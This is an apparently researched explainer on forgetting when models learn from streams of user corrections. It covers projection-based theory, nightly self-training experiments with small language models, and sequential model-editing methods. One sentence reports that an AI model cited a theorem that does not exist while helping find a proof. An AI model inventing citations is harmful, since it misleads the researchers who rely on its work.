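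No single correction determines both weights. A purely personal request has the input $(0,1)$ and should get a bluntness of 0. This requires $w_2 = 0$ but leaves $w_1$ free, so every point on the line $w_2 = 0$ fits the correction exactly. Large networks are similar, because they have far more weights than a few corrections can determine.

Which of the perfect solutions training reaches depends on where it starts. For a linear model with squared loss, each gradient step moves the weights along the task's own inputs and in no other direction. Training to convergence therefore ends at the solution nearest to the starting point, which is the foot of a perpendicular dropped onto the solution line. This operation is a projection. The next task starts from there and projects the weights onto its own line. If $P_t$ is the projection for task $t$, then

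$$w_k - w^* = P_k P_{k-1} \cdots P_1 (w_0 - w^*)$$

A projection never increases the model's distance to $w^*$, but the loss on an old task can grow even while the model approaches $w^*$. This is because the loss depends on the distance to that task's line. When inputs have length 1, the loss equals the square of this distance.

### Two tasks at an angle

Suppose the model has learned the purely personal task and its weights are now $(0,0)$. The next correction concerns a request that is equally technical and personal, with input $(0.71, 0.71)$. Users want a bluntness of 0.71, but the model gives 0. The correction doesn't show that users want bluntness because of the technical part of the request, so training raises both weights equally, to $(0.5, 0.5)$. The mixed request now gets the right answer, but a purely personal request gets a bluntness of 0.5 instead of 0, which is a loss of 0.25.

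In general, let the two solution lines meet at an angle $a$, and let the model be at distance 1 from the crossing point after the earlier task. Projecting onto the later task's line leaves it at distance $\cos a$ from the crossing point and $\cos a \sin a$ from the earlier line. The loss on the earlier task is therefore

$$\cos^2 a \,\sin^2 a = \tfrac14 \sin^2 2a$$

This is greatest at 45 degrees, where it equals 0.25. At 0 degrees the tasks have the same line, so there is nothing to forget. At 90 degrees the later correction concerns a purely technical request, so training changes only $w_1$ and reaches $w^*$ exactly. With more weights, two tasks can have several angles between them. Evron and colleagues prove that the later task causes no forgetting, whatever the right answers are, exactly when all these angles are 0 or 90 degrees.

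Repeating the tasks changes the angle at which the loss is highest. If the model alternates between the two tasks for ten rounds, the loss at 45 degrees falls from 0.25 to about one millionth. The loss is now highest at about 13 degrees, where it has only fallen from 0.048 to 0.019. Similar tasks interfere little at first, but each projection also moves the weights only a short distance, so the model takes a long time to reach weights that solve both.

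### A slow turn

Most streams don't alternate neatly between two tasks. Suppose instead that users start with purely personal requests, and their requests gradually become more technical. Ten more tasks follow the purely personal one, each with a solution line rotated 9 degrees from the previous one, and the final task is purely technical. All the corrections are right, and $w^*$ satisfies every one.

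The first of the ten requests is almost entirely personal and has a target bluntness of 0.16. Its small technical part is the correct explanation for that target. But training changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so most of the change goes to the personal weight. The same thing happens at each later step, though less strongly each time.

| Rotation so far | Bluntness on a purely personal request | Loss on the task just before | Loss on the purely personal task |
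|---|---|---|---|
| 9° | 0.15 | 0.024 | 0.02 |
| 27° | 0.44 | 0.023 | 0.19 |
| 45° | 0.66 | 0.022 | 0.44 |
| 72° | 0.86 | 0.020 | 0.74 |
| 90° | 0.88 | 0.019 | 0.78 |

Each step raises the loss on the task just before it by about 0.02, and these increases add up to only 0.21. Yet the loss on the purely personal task ends at 0.78, because loss is a squared distance. Ten equal moves in the same direction cover ten times the distance of one move and produce a hundred times the loss. Here the moves are not quite parallel, so the loss grows more slowly than that, but still much faster than it would by addition.

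Comparing each new version only with the one before would give about 0.02 every time, so drift must be defined against a fixed reference model. If personal requests are on the developer's list, drift on them is 0.78 as well, because the reference model handled them perfectly. A single jump from the purely personal task to the purely technical one would have caused no forgetting.

Turning more slowly makes the result worse. With 100 steps of 0.9 degrees, each step raises the loss on the previous task by less than 0.00025, but the loss on the purely personal task ends at 0.98.

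Evron and colleagues use the same mechanism to show how severe forgetting can get. Their measure averages forgetting over all the tasks seen. For the ten-step turn, the average is only 0.39, because the later tasks resemble the final one and the model still does well on them. The average can come close to 1, the largest value possible in their setting, if consecutive tasks stay similar but most are placed close to the first task, almost at right angles to the last. The remaining gap to 1 shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

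In the toy model, suppose 950 purely personal requests arrive, followed by 50 that shift to purely technical in equal steps. Average forgetting ends at 0.93, even though the corrections don't conflict. If the same 1,000 corrections are shuffled, it almost always ends very close to zero, because the one purely technical request usually comes right after a purely personal one, and that jump takes the model to $w^*$.

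### Low regret can go with high forgetting

The slow turn nevertheless has low regret, because each request resembles the last and so the model is always nearly right about the next one. Since $w^*$ has zero loss on every task, regret here is the sum of the model's losses on each task just before it trains on that task. This sum is 0.22 over the ten-step turn and 0.024 over the 100-step turn.

In this example, the regret and the final loss on the purely personal task add up to 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, each projection reduces the squared distance to $w^*$ by the squared length of the move, and with inputs of length 1 this equals the loss just before training. A model that makes few mistakes along the way therefore learns little about $w^*$. The direct jump has a regret of 1 and no forgetting. More generally, Evron and colleagues report that tasks at right angles cause large regret and no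 forgetting, while in their worst-case sequence the average regret per task approaches 0 as forgetting approaches 1.

A developer who tracks only how well the live model handles current requests is measuring something close to regret, so this figure can improve while the model loses its earlier behaviour.

### Repeating and shuffling the tasks

Forgetting can't stay high if the tasks keep coming back. For $T$ tasks in a fixed cycle, with $T$ at least 3 and more than $T$ complete cycles, Evron and colleagues prove that the worst-case forgetting after $k$ updates lies between

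$$\frac{T^2}{24\,e\,k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min\left\{\frac{T^2}{\sqrt{k}},\; \frac{T^2(d-r_{\max})}{2k}\right\}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $r_{\max}$ is the largest number of independent equations in any task. The $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ bound doesn't depend on the size of the model, but it is loose. With ten tasks, it rules nothing out until the model has gone through the whole cycle 1,000 times. The lower bound at that point is about 0.00015, so the truth could be far better.

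If the tasks come in random order, with repeats allowed, the expected forgetting is at most $9(d-\bar r)/k$, where $\bar r$ is the average number of independent equations per task. The bound no longer depends on the number of different tasks. But $d-\bar r$ is roughly the number of weights a typical task leaves free, which is in the millions or billions for a large network, so the bound is useless there.

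Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, removed the bound's dependence on model size. They showed that training on a task until convergence is equivalent to one gradient step on a modified loss, so they could use existing analyses of gradient descent. Their bound falls as $1/k^{1/4}$. They also proved the first bound for random order without repeats, $1/T^{1/4}$, so shuffling can prevent catastrophic forgetting in a long sequence even if the model sees each task only once. Later that year, Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, improved the rate to $1/\sqrt{k}$, both with and without repeats.

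For a live product, random order means a steady, well-mixed population of users. The slow turn doesn't meet that condition, so none of these bounds apply to it. A developer who collects corrections into batches can shuffle each batch, but this helps little if the turn takes months and each batch covers a few hours.

### Choosing the order on purpose

If tasks at right angles are harmless and tasks separated by small angles are dangerous, a developer with a set of corrections might do better by always picking a very different task next than by shuffling. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, tested two such greedy rules. One picks the unused task whose solutions are farthest from the current weights, and the other picks the task with the largest current error. Both are meant to make each projection as long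 as possible, because a long projection brings the model much closer to $w^*$.

On 50 artificial regression tasks, both rules lowered the average loss faster than random order did. They also did better than random order on 50 image-classification tasks, where the researchers trained a linear classifier on top of a fixed network. The largest-error rule worked about as well when the researchers estimated the errors from only 1% of the data, so it need not require much computation.

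However, Tsipory and colleagues construct collections of tasks on which both rules fail if each task may appear only once. For a model with $d \ge 30$ weights and $d - 1$ tasks, the final average loss is at least $\tfrac18 - \tfrac{1}{4d}$, so it stays above a tenth however many tasks there are. Random order does not fail in this way. If the greedy rule that maximises distance may repeat tasks, its loss falls at least as fast as $1/k^{1/3}$.

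The researchers suggest starting greedily and switching to random order once the moves become short. This hybrid keeps the guarantee for random order, and in their experiment did better than random order but worse than the purely greedy rule. The failures come from specially built collections, so they may be rare in practice. But if a stream is open to the public, someone could submit corrections designed to cause them.

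Greedy ordering also leads to high regret during training, because it puts very different tasks in a row and the model makes large errors on each new one. If the model serves users throughout training, those errors reach them.

### Holding each update back

The other option is to leave the order alone and limit how far each task can move the model. Regularisation does this by adding a penalty for leaving the previous weights:

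$$w_t = \arg\min_w \;\tfrac12\|X_t w - y_t\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda_t}{2}\|w - w_{t-1}\|^2$$

Here $X_t$ contains the task's inputs and $y_t$ the correct outputs. For a single correction with an input of length 1, the model moves a fraction $1/(1+\lambda_t)$ of the distance to the solution line. In the ten-step turn, $\lambda = 1$ halves every move. The loss on the purely personal task then ends at 0.51 instead of 0.78, but the final task is left with a loss of 0.014. The model also ends closer to $w^*$, because it doesn't move all the way to each new solution line.

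Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, prove that for tasks in random order with repeats, no method can guarantee an expected loss that falls faster than $1/k$, because some tasks may not have appeared yet. A well-chosen fixed penalty comes close, with $\log k / k$, but the developer has to know the length of the stream in advance. For 1,000 tasks, the paper's choice of penalty lets a single correction cover about 14% of the distance. A penalty that increases along the stream reaches $1/k$. Taking fewer gradient steps on each successive task has a similar effect.

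For about a year, increasing regularisation was the only method with a proof of the optimal rate, but plain training now has one too. In April 2026, Dereziński and Dong (2026) proved a rate of $1/k^{3/4}$ in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*. The Kaczmarz method, published in 1937 for solving linear equations, uses the same chain of projections as plain training. In June, they reported a proof of $1/k$ in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026). Google's Gemini Deep Think found a useful connection to another branch of mathematics, although it cited a theorem that doesn't exist, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro then produced the proof.

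| Training on tasks in random order | Published | Rate | Rate at $k$ = 10,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2025 | $1/k^{1/4}$ | 0.1 |
| Plain | 2025 | $1/k^{1/2}$ | 0.01 |
| Fixed regularisation | 2025 | $\log k/k$ | 0.0009 |
| Increasing regularisation | 2025 | $1/k$ | 0.0001 |
| Plain | April 2026 | $1/k^{3/4}$ | 0.001 |
| Plain | June 2026 | $1/k$ | 0.0001 |

Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, give a simpler proof with explicit constants. With the largest possible loss scaled to 1, their result limits the expected average loss after 1,000 random tasks to about 0.009, compared with 0.41 under the $1/\sqrt{k}$ bound from 2025, which has a constant of 13. Both results describe the same plain training, so the earlier bounds were too pessimistic, and some of the apparent advantage of regularisation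 came from those loose bounds.

Regularisation may still help with streams that aren't random, as it does in the slow turn. But a penalty that keeps increasing works like the shrinking step size in the one-number model, so it also makes the model slow to follow users who change their minds.

### When no single model satisfies everyone

All the guarantees so far assume that one set of weights solves every task, and most also assume a linear model. The $1/\sqrt{k}$ rate of Attia and colleagues holds for any smooth, bowl-shaped loss, and a broader theorem by Schliserman and Koren improves it to $1/k$, up to logarithmic factors. Very wide neural networks can behave almost linearly during training if their weights barely move, which is the usual argument for studying linear models first. But a language model updated for months may not stay close to linear.

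For user corrections, the assumption that a common solution exists is the more doubtful one. Evron and colleagues note that it excludes cases in which forgetting is beneficial because a new task contradicts an old one. Suppose some users want a bluntness of 0 on purely personal requests and equally many want 1. The solution lines, $w_2 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, are parallel, so no solution satisfies both groups. Full training on either correction leaves a loss of 1 on the other, so forgetting stays at about one half in any order. A compromise of $w_2 = 0.5$ would halve this to 0.25, but full training on each correction always moves $w_2$ all the way to 0 or 1.

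Smaller steps bring the model near the compromise and leave it fluctuating there. The broader theorem of Schliserman and Koren shows the price. Its bound on the excess loss has two parts, which up to logarithmic factors are proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\eta T} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta\,\sigma_\star^2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $T$ is now the number of updates, and $\sigma_\star^2$ measures how strongly individual corrections still pull on the model at the best compromise. If one model satisfies everyone, $\sigma_\star^2$ is zero and only the part that shrinks with time remains. If users disagree, a constant step leaves a part that doesn't shrink. Choosing the step to suit the length of the stream gives a rate of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, so disagreement makes learning much slower even in the best case. The excess loss also counts only the distance from the best compromise. The compromise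 itself still fails both groups.

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, calculate what happens when each task has its own right answer. Task $i$ has true weights $w_i^*$, and the inputs are random. The model has $p$ weights and sees $n$ examples per task, with $n$ smaller than $p$. Let $r = 1 - n/p$. Without noise in the examples, the expected forgetting of one task after training on another is

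$$(1-r)\left(\|w_2^* - w_1^*\|^2 - r\,\|w_1^*\|^2\right)$$

Forgetting here is the increase in error on new examples from the earlier task, so it can be negative. With 50 examples, 100 weights and true weights of length 1, training on the later task lowers the error on the earlier one from 0.5 to 0.25 if both tasks have the same true weights. If their true weights are at right angles, the error rises from 0.5 to 1.25, which is worse than an untrained model's error of 1. Later training starts to raise the error when the angle between the true weights reaches about 41 degrees.

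Forgetting approaches zero as the number of weights $p$ grows, but unless the number of examples grows too, this happens because each task hardly changes the model. By Lin and colleagues' formula for the overall error, the model then ends up no better than an untrained one.

With more than two tasks, the expected influence of task $i$ on the final weights is $(1-r)\,r^{T-i}$. This is the same recency weighting as in the one-number model, with $n/p$ as the step size. Because of this weighting, when users disagree but their true weights all have the same length, the average error is lowest if the most unusual tasks come first and the most typical ones last. For a shared model, this would mean training on the minority's corrections early and letting the majority's partly overwrite them, which would lower the average error but make the model less accurate for the minority.

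## What long streams of corrections do in experiments

The guarantees in the previous section assume that every correction is right and that the model learns exactly what the user meant. Users' reactions often meet neither condition, and most experiments that use them last only a few rounds. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small language models every night for up to a simulated year, long enough to see what happens when some lessons are wrong. In research on model editing, by contrast, which changes a model's weights to fix one fact at a time, every correction is exactly what the experimenter wants, so any damage comes from how the edits change the weights.

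### A shop assistant that trains every night

Kongsilp's main model is a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, and training changes only an adapter. The model works in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it gets a request such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, then searches and browses for a product to buy. An attempt ends with a purchase or after 15 steps. The shop's software scores each attempt from 0 to 1 by how well the product matches the request, and Kongsilp counts anything below 0.5 as a failure.

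Each day the model makes 30 attempts, and a simulated user reacts to them. A judge picks the attempts worth learning from, which become that day's lessons. At night, the model trains on these and on recent earlier lessons by supervised fine-tuning. Regular exams score the model from 0 to 100 on 50 requests that it never trains on. The 127 runs differ mainly in the judge they use.

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt |
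|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score, which no deployed product would have |
| Stated verdict | A fixed rule that knows which kind of reaction the simulated user chose, so it never misreads one |
| Self-judging | The model's own review of its steps and its purchase, in some runs with the user's words added |
| Reader | A separate frozen model that gets the request and the user's reaction, but not the result |

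When answers were judged against the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. One such run continued for a year and scored 61 on the last day. Models that were never trained still scored 14 after two weeks.

Nearly all the improvement came from completing more purchases, and the model didn't get better at choosing products. Before training, it bought something on 19% of exam tasks and earned 67 points per purchase, an average of 13 points per task. After two weeks of training with true outcomes, it bought something on 99% of tasks and earned 63 points per purchase, an average of 62 points per task.

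### When the model judges itself

Self-judging, in which models reviewed their own attempts, worked almost as well at first, but the average score fell from 55 on day 7 to 27 on day 14. Adding the user's words to the review didn't help, and those runs averaged 45 and then 23. Kongsilp let five more runs of this kind continue for a year. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6. By day 14 it had dropped to 15, no better than before training, and after a year it was 5, with three of the five runs at 0.

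Trying to protect what the adapter had already learned made little difference. Kongsilp tried halving the learning rate every four days, and also freezing the adapter every two days and adding a new one. All the designs scored between 46 and 53 on day 7 and between 26 and 38 on day 14.

The lessons may have caused the decline, since 17 to 47% of what the self-judging models accepted were failures, but self-judging runs with more of these failures did only slightly worse than those with fewer. Retries may also have played a role. With every judge except the true outcome, the model got one retry after a rejected attempt, and an accepted retry provided a preference pair for DPO. Kongsilp didn't test the true outcome with retries or self-judging without them, so the cause remains uncertain.

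The stated verdict let through at most seven lessons per run in two weeks, and none of them was a failure. Three of its five runs still reached 54 to 61, while the other two stayed at 14 to 19, so a handful of correct lessons can be enough to teach the basic routine.

### Thanks for a failure

Kongsilp's early simulated users reacted plainly and said "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase. Real people are often polite about failures, so later experiments used Google's Gemini to write messages for simulated users with different personalities. In one attempt, the model never bought the loafers, but the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the top score with 92% confidence, so the failed attempt became a lesson.

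On the first night, three of five runs accepted one to three attempts like this. Their scores fell to 0–3 the next day and never recovered. The other two runs ended at 55 and 57, close to the scores of the runs with true outcomes.

One bad night probably had such lasting effects because failures led to more failures. An attempt without a purchase usually ran for all 15 steps, while a good one took three or four. The training treated every step as a separate example, so a single failure could outweigh several successes. A model that has stopped buying also gives users nothing to approve of. In the simulation, half of the users give up when it buys nothing, so 30 attempts produce about 15 give-ups. When Kongsilp later tested this reader on recorded reactions, it classified 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes. At that rate, about two give-ups a day would become new lessons in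 not buying. In the three collapsed runs, at least 96% of all lessons were failures.

Kongsilp then changed the training so that each attempt counted once, however long it was, and the model trained only after five new lessons. Two of five runs still collapsed.

Changing the reader worked better. The new version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort don't count. On the recorded reactions, this cut the misread give-ups and polite complaints from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the reader also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. The test also makes the new reader look better than it is, because Kongsilp built the reader after seeing the collapses, and its labelling guide contained a message almost identical to the one about the loafers.

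A bigger reader may not solve the problem either. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the new reader's training data had also written some of the reactions, yet it classed about half of its own politely unhappy messages and half of its sarcastic ones as approval.

### Clean lessons that faded

With the stricter reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth had collapsed after accepting a single give-up on the first night. Kongsilp extended all five runs to 60 days. The four good runs slowly declined, scoring 36 to 44 on day 30 and 9 to 22 on day 60, even though only 2 to 10% of their lessons were failures. Runs with true outcomes still scored 62.

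The runs whose gains faded learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for runs that learned from the true outcome. Kongsilp does not settle on a cause and notes that earlier runs with even fewer lessons kept their gains. But the earlier runs lasted only two weeks, and this decline began later than that.

Overfitting is another possibility. Each night's training covered roughly the 40 to 50 most recent lessons. At 20 lessons a day, a lesson stays in training for two or three days, but at two a day it stays for about three weeks, so the model keeps training on the same few purchases. Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day. If runs with that limit also fade, misread reactions can't be the main cause.

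### Customers who cannot check the result

The shop's users always knew whether a purchase was right, but people in customer service often can't tell whether a request was handled correctly, so Kongsilp repeated the experiment on τ²-bench. In this benchmark, the model changes bookings and orders for a simulated customer, and success depends on the final state of a database that the customer never sees. The models trained on airline and retail tasks for 30 days, and the exam also included telecom tasks, which they never practised.

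Even before training, 20 of the 34 conversations that the reader accepted were failures. The reader had correctly understood that the customers were sincerely thankful, but the customers didn't know that the model had used the wrong payment method or broken a rule. During training, 80% of the accepted lessons were failures.

The table gives the share of exam tasks that a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed before and after training.

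| Judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |

With the reader, the overall score fell from 23% to 4%. The smaller model kept its airline and retail scores, but its telecom score fell from 31% to 17%.

Using the true outcome didn't prevent losses either. All the resulting lessons were correct, yet the larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of these lessons came from airline tasks, which the models completed more often, so learning only from successes may narrow a model toward what it already does well. The evidence for this is limited, with only three runs per condition and no untrained runs for comparison. Changes of less than 10 points could be chance, including the gain on airline tasks and the loss on retail. The loss on telecom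 is more convincing because it occurred in all six runs with true outcomes.

### How much the failures explain

Kongsilp also compared all 97 of the 14-day shop runs that had learned at least one lesson. The rank correlation between the share of failures among a run's lessons and its final score was −0.81. A value of −1 would mean that runs with a higher share of failures always ended with lower scores. Without the true-outcome runs, which all had no failures and high scores, the correlation was −0.61.

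This correlation is partly circular. A model that has collapsed produces only failed attempts, so its later lessons are failures whatever caused the collapse.

All runs start from about the same level, so a failure accepted on the first night can't be the result of a later collapse. Kongsilp looked at the 20 two-week runs that used a reader. Seven accepted a failure on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, twelve ended at 28 or higher, and one, which never accepted any lesson, ended at 6. The runs used different readers and simulated users, so the comparison isn't a randomised experiment. A stricter test would add one failed attempt to the first night of otherwise identical runs.

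It is unclear how far these results apply to deployed products. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones in the shop. The models were tiny by current standards, and most conditions had only three to five runs. The skill being measured was also unusually fragile, because a model that stops pressing one button loses nearly all its points. A model that could reliably complete purchases before this training might still do so after a bad first night of it.

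### Fixing one fact at a time

Model editing avoids the problem of misread reactions because each edit specifies a question and the answer the model should give. Researchers mostly take edits from two collections, ZsRE, which contains true facts, and CounterFact, which contains deliberately false statements so that the model is unlikely to give the target answer already. An edit is correct here if it states exactly what the experimenter wants, whether or not it is true.

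The most common approach, locate-and-edit, first finds the layers that matter most for recalling a fact. It treats a weight matrix $W$ in such a layer as a lookup table. A key $k$, a list of numbers that represents the subject, goes in, and a value $v = Wk$, which represents what the model recalls about it, comes out. The editor searches for a new value $v^*$ that makes the model give the desired answer, then changes the matrix so that the key produces it. In its simplest form, the update is

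$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{\|k\|^2}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives $v^*$. For any other key $k'$, the output changes by $(v^* - Wk)$ times $k \cdot k' / \|k\|^2$. The outputs for keys at right angles to $k$ therefore stay the same, and the output for a key of the same length as $k$ with a cosine similarity of 0.1 changes a tenth as much as the output for $k$. This is the projection from the previous section, applied to each row of $W$. Practical editing methods also use statistics about typical keys to change their outputs less.

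The formula suggests that two edits about the same subject will interfere with each other, because their keys are nearly the same. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) tested this with three editing methods. The first edit in a sequence survived much less well when the last edit was about the same subject than when it was about a different one.

### Gradual forgetting, then sudden collapse

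Early studies mostly tested one edit at a time. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead made hundreds of edits in a row, never editing the same subject twice. They compared ROME, which edits one layer, with MEMIT, which edits several.

With ROME, almost every new edit worked at first, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then a single edit made it lose nearly everything at once, including the ability to accept further edits. This happened after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sequence.

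Gupta and colleagues then applied the edit that had triggered the collapse to a fresh copy of the model. With ROME, this edit alone disabled the model. Such edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal ones, so the sudden collapse came from a few edits that ROME handled badly, not from accumulation. With MEMIT, the model lasted longer, until about 1,400 edits, and the edit that triggered its collapse did no such harm to a fresh copy, so that collapse depended on the earlier edits.

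Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain how such damage builds up. For the simple update above, the size of the matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) changes with the $n$-th edit as follows:

$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v^*\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

where $v_{\text{old}} = W_{n-1}k$ is the value before the edit. The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. The editor computes $v^*$ on the model as it is now, after all the earlier edits. Liu and colleagues measured that a larger matrix leads to longer values, and that $\|v^*\|^2$ increases faster than $\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2$. On average, each edit therefore multiplies $\|W\|^2$ by roughly the same factor, slightly above 1. If that factor were 1.005, no single edit would look alarming, but 1,000 of them would make $\|W\|^2$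 almost 150 times as large.

This runaway effect can't happen with the projections in the previous section, because their targets are fixed in advance, whereas the targets here depend on the damaged model.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found the same growth and reported that it makes the edited layers contribute far more to the model's output than before. Their editor stops the search for each new value early and penalises this growth. It made 10,000 edits without reducing performance on other tasks.

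Liu and colleagues rescale every new value to the typical length measured on the unedited model, which makes the growth level off. In their tests on Llama 3 8B, they define collapse as the point where a combined score for the edits, rephrased questions and related facts falls to 60 out of 100. Rescaling delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. But after all 20,877 CounterFact edits with the best combination of methods, the model preferred the original answer on 60% of related facts that should have stayed the same, compared with 90% before editing and 50% for guessing.

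A short test can easily miss these effects. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) presents editing as robust after a five-edit test in which accuracy on the first fact fell only from 55.0% to 53.5%. At that pace, though, another 100 edits would lower accuracy by more than 37 points.

### Restricting the edit

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to prevent interference by restricting the directions in which an edit can change the matrix. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. Then they compute a projection matrix $P$ that removes from any update $\Delta$ the directions these keys use, so that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$ and

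$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The outputs for all the old keys stay the same, however large the update is. In the previous section's terms, the method forces every edit to be at right angles to the protected knowledge. A further penalty discourages changes to earlier edits. In practice, the old outputs are only approximately preserved, because few directions are completely unused and Fang and colleagues treat barely used directions as free.

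After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% when the edits were made with MEMIT. But it preferred the right answer for only 68% of related facts, down from 89% before the edits, so the guarantee didn't cover every fact that should have stayed the same.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit**"*, confirmed the success rate at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer to the old one.

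| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models were at chance level. GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain, and Suresh and Hariharan can't rule out a measurement error. Llama 3 8B also got worse at other tasks. Its score on a yes-or-no reading test fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 by 10,000 edits. After about 5,000 edits, the model was also less able to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones.

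Even at 2,000 edits, some models passed the preference test but wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the editing or a software fault caused this. AlphaEdit barely worked on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because their layers are built differently.

The safe number of edits depends on the model and the editing method. Liu and colleagues made one edit at a time instead of in batches of 100, and AlphaEdit collapsed at about 4,000 edits on Llama 3 8B. When they added their rescaling, it got through the entire stream. On Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit without rescaling still had a success rate of 85% after all 20,877 edits.

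When editing methods fail on long streams, they often damage earlier edits most. *HiEdit* (2026) reports this for several methods, including AlphaEdit, in examples from streams of up to 20,000 edits. Its own method, which edits different layers for different facts, kept both early and recent edits in those examples.

A model may do poorly on old edits because it forgot them or because it never learned them properly. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates the two by testing the final model on the earliest and latest quarters of the edits. Models edited by fine-tuning or DPO did much better on the latest quarter, so they had forgotten the earlier edits. Models edited with an editor called WISE did equally poorly on both, which suggests interference among the stored edits.

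### Storing corrections outside the weights

Another option is to leave the weights alone. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach a list of corrections, called a codebook, to one layer. Each entry has a key $k_i$, a stored value $v_i$ and a radius $\epsilon_i$. When an input reaches the layer as activation $q$, the system finds the nearest key and computes

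$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \|q - k_i\| < \epsilon_i \\ \text{the layer's usual output} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A correction far from all existing keys becomes a new entry. If it is close to an entry with the same answer, the system widens that entry's radius to include it. If the answers differ, the system adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys, so that they don't overlap.

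Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model and measured F1, which reflects how much an answer overlaps with the right one. GRACE scored 0.96 on the edited questions and 0.69 on the model's original task, where the unedited model had scored 0.72. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.82 on the edited questions and 0.56 on the original task. GRACE needed only 137 entries for the 1,000 edits because many of them shared an answer. In a test with over 1,300 corrected sentences, where almost every answer was unique, it needed a separate entry for nearly every edit.

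A developer can inspect the codebook and delete an entry to undo an edit, which isn't possible when thousands of edits share a matrix. However, the model ran about a third slower with the codebook. Edits also don't carry over to related facts. If someone updates the model's answer about the latest pandemic, its answer about the previous pandemic stays the same.

GRACE showed a more serious weakness in *UniEdit* (2025), a later benchmark of editing methods. It did little better than the unedited model on rephrased or related questions, although its performance hardly changed over long sequences of edits. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* found that GRACE's success on the edits themselves declined, and so attributes its apparent stability to leaving unrelated answers unchanged. A wider radius would apply edits to more rephrased questions, but also to more unrelated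 ones.

SERAC, an older method that also stores edits outside the model, first trains on example edits to recognise related questions. In the *UniEdit* tests it was both stable and better at generalising. According to *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), such a memory works the same way whether edits arrive together or one by one. GRACE is a partial exception, because the first of two similar corrections becomes the key and the later one only widens that key's radius.

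### The same edits in a different order

The order of edits affects the result, as expected if each edit depends on the current weights. Liu and colleagues made the same 1,500 edits with AlphaEdit in three orders, and the combined scores were 81.8, 82.8 and 54.7. Only the worst order had fallen below the collapse threshold of 60, so order may matter mainly because it changes how soon the model collapses. Rescaling reduced the gap between the best and worst order from 28.1 points to 2.8. With MEMIT, the gap was already 34.4 points after 300 edits.

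In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) studied edits that remove knowledge, such as the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. In three small models, he removed that fact and one about the Louvre in both orders. The final weights from the two orders differed by 81 to 100% of the size of the two edits together. For the Eiffel Tower fact and an unrelated one about the programming language Python, the difference was 47 to 68%.

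The order of the edits could also affect how well a model recalled a fact that neither edit concerned. In one model, the right answer about the Colosseum had an average per-token probability of about 43% after one order and 0.15% after the other.

Schessl also computed a series of removals on the original model and added them up, which gives the same result in any order. When Schessl instead computed each removal on the latest version of the model, the final weights differed from this sum by 61 to 71% of the total edit. If requests keep arriving, a developer can avoid the second procedure entirely only by keeping the original model and computing every edit on it.

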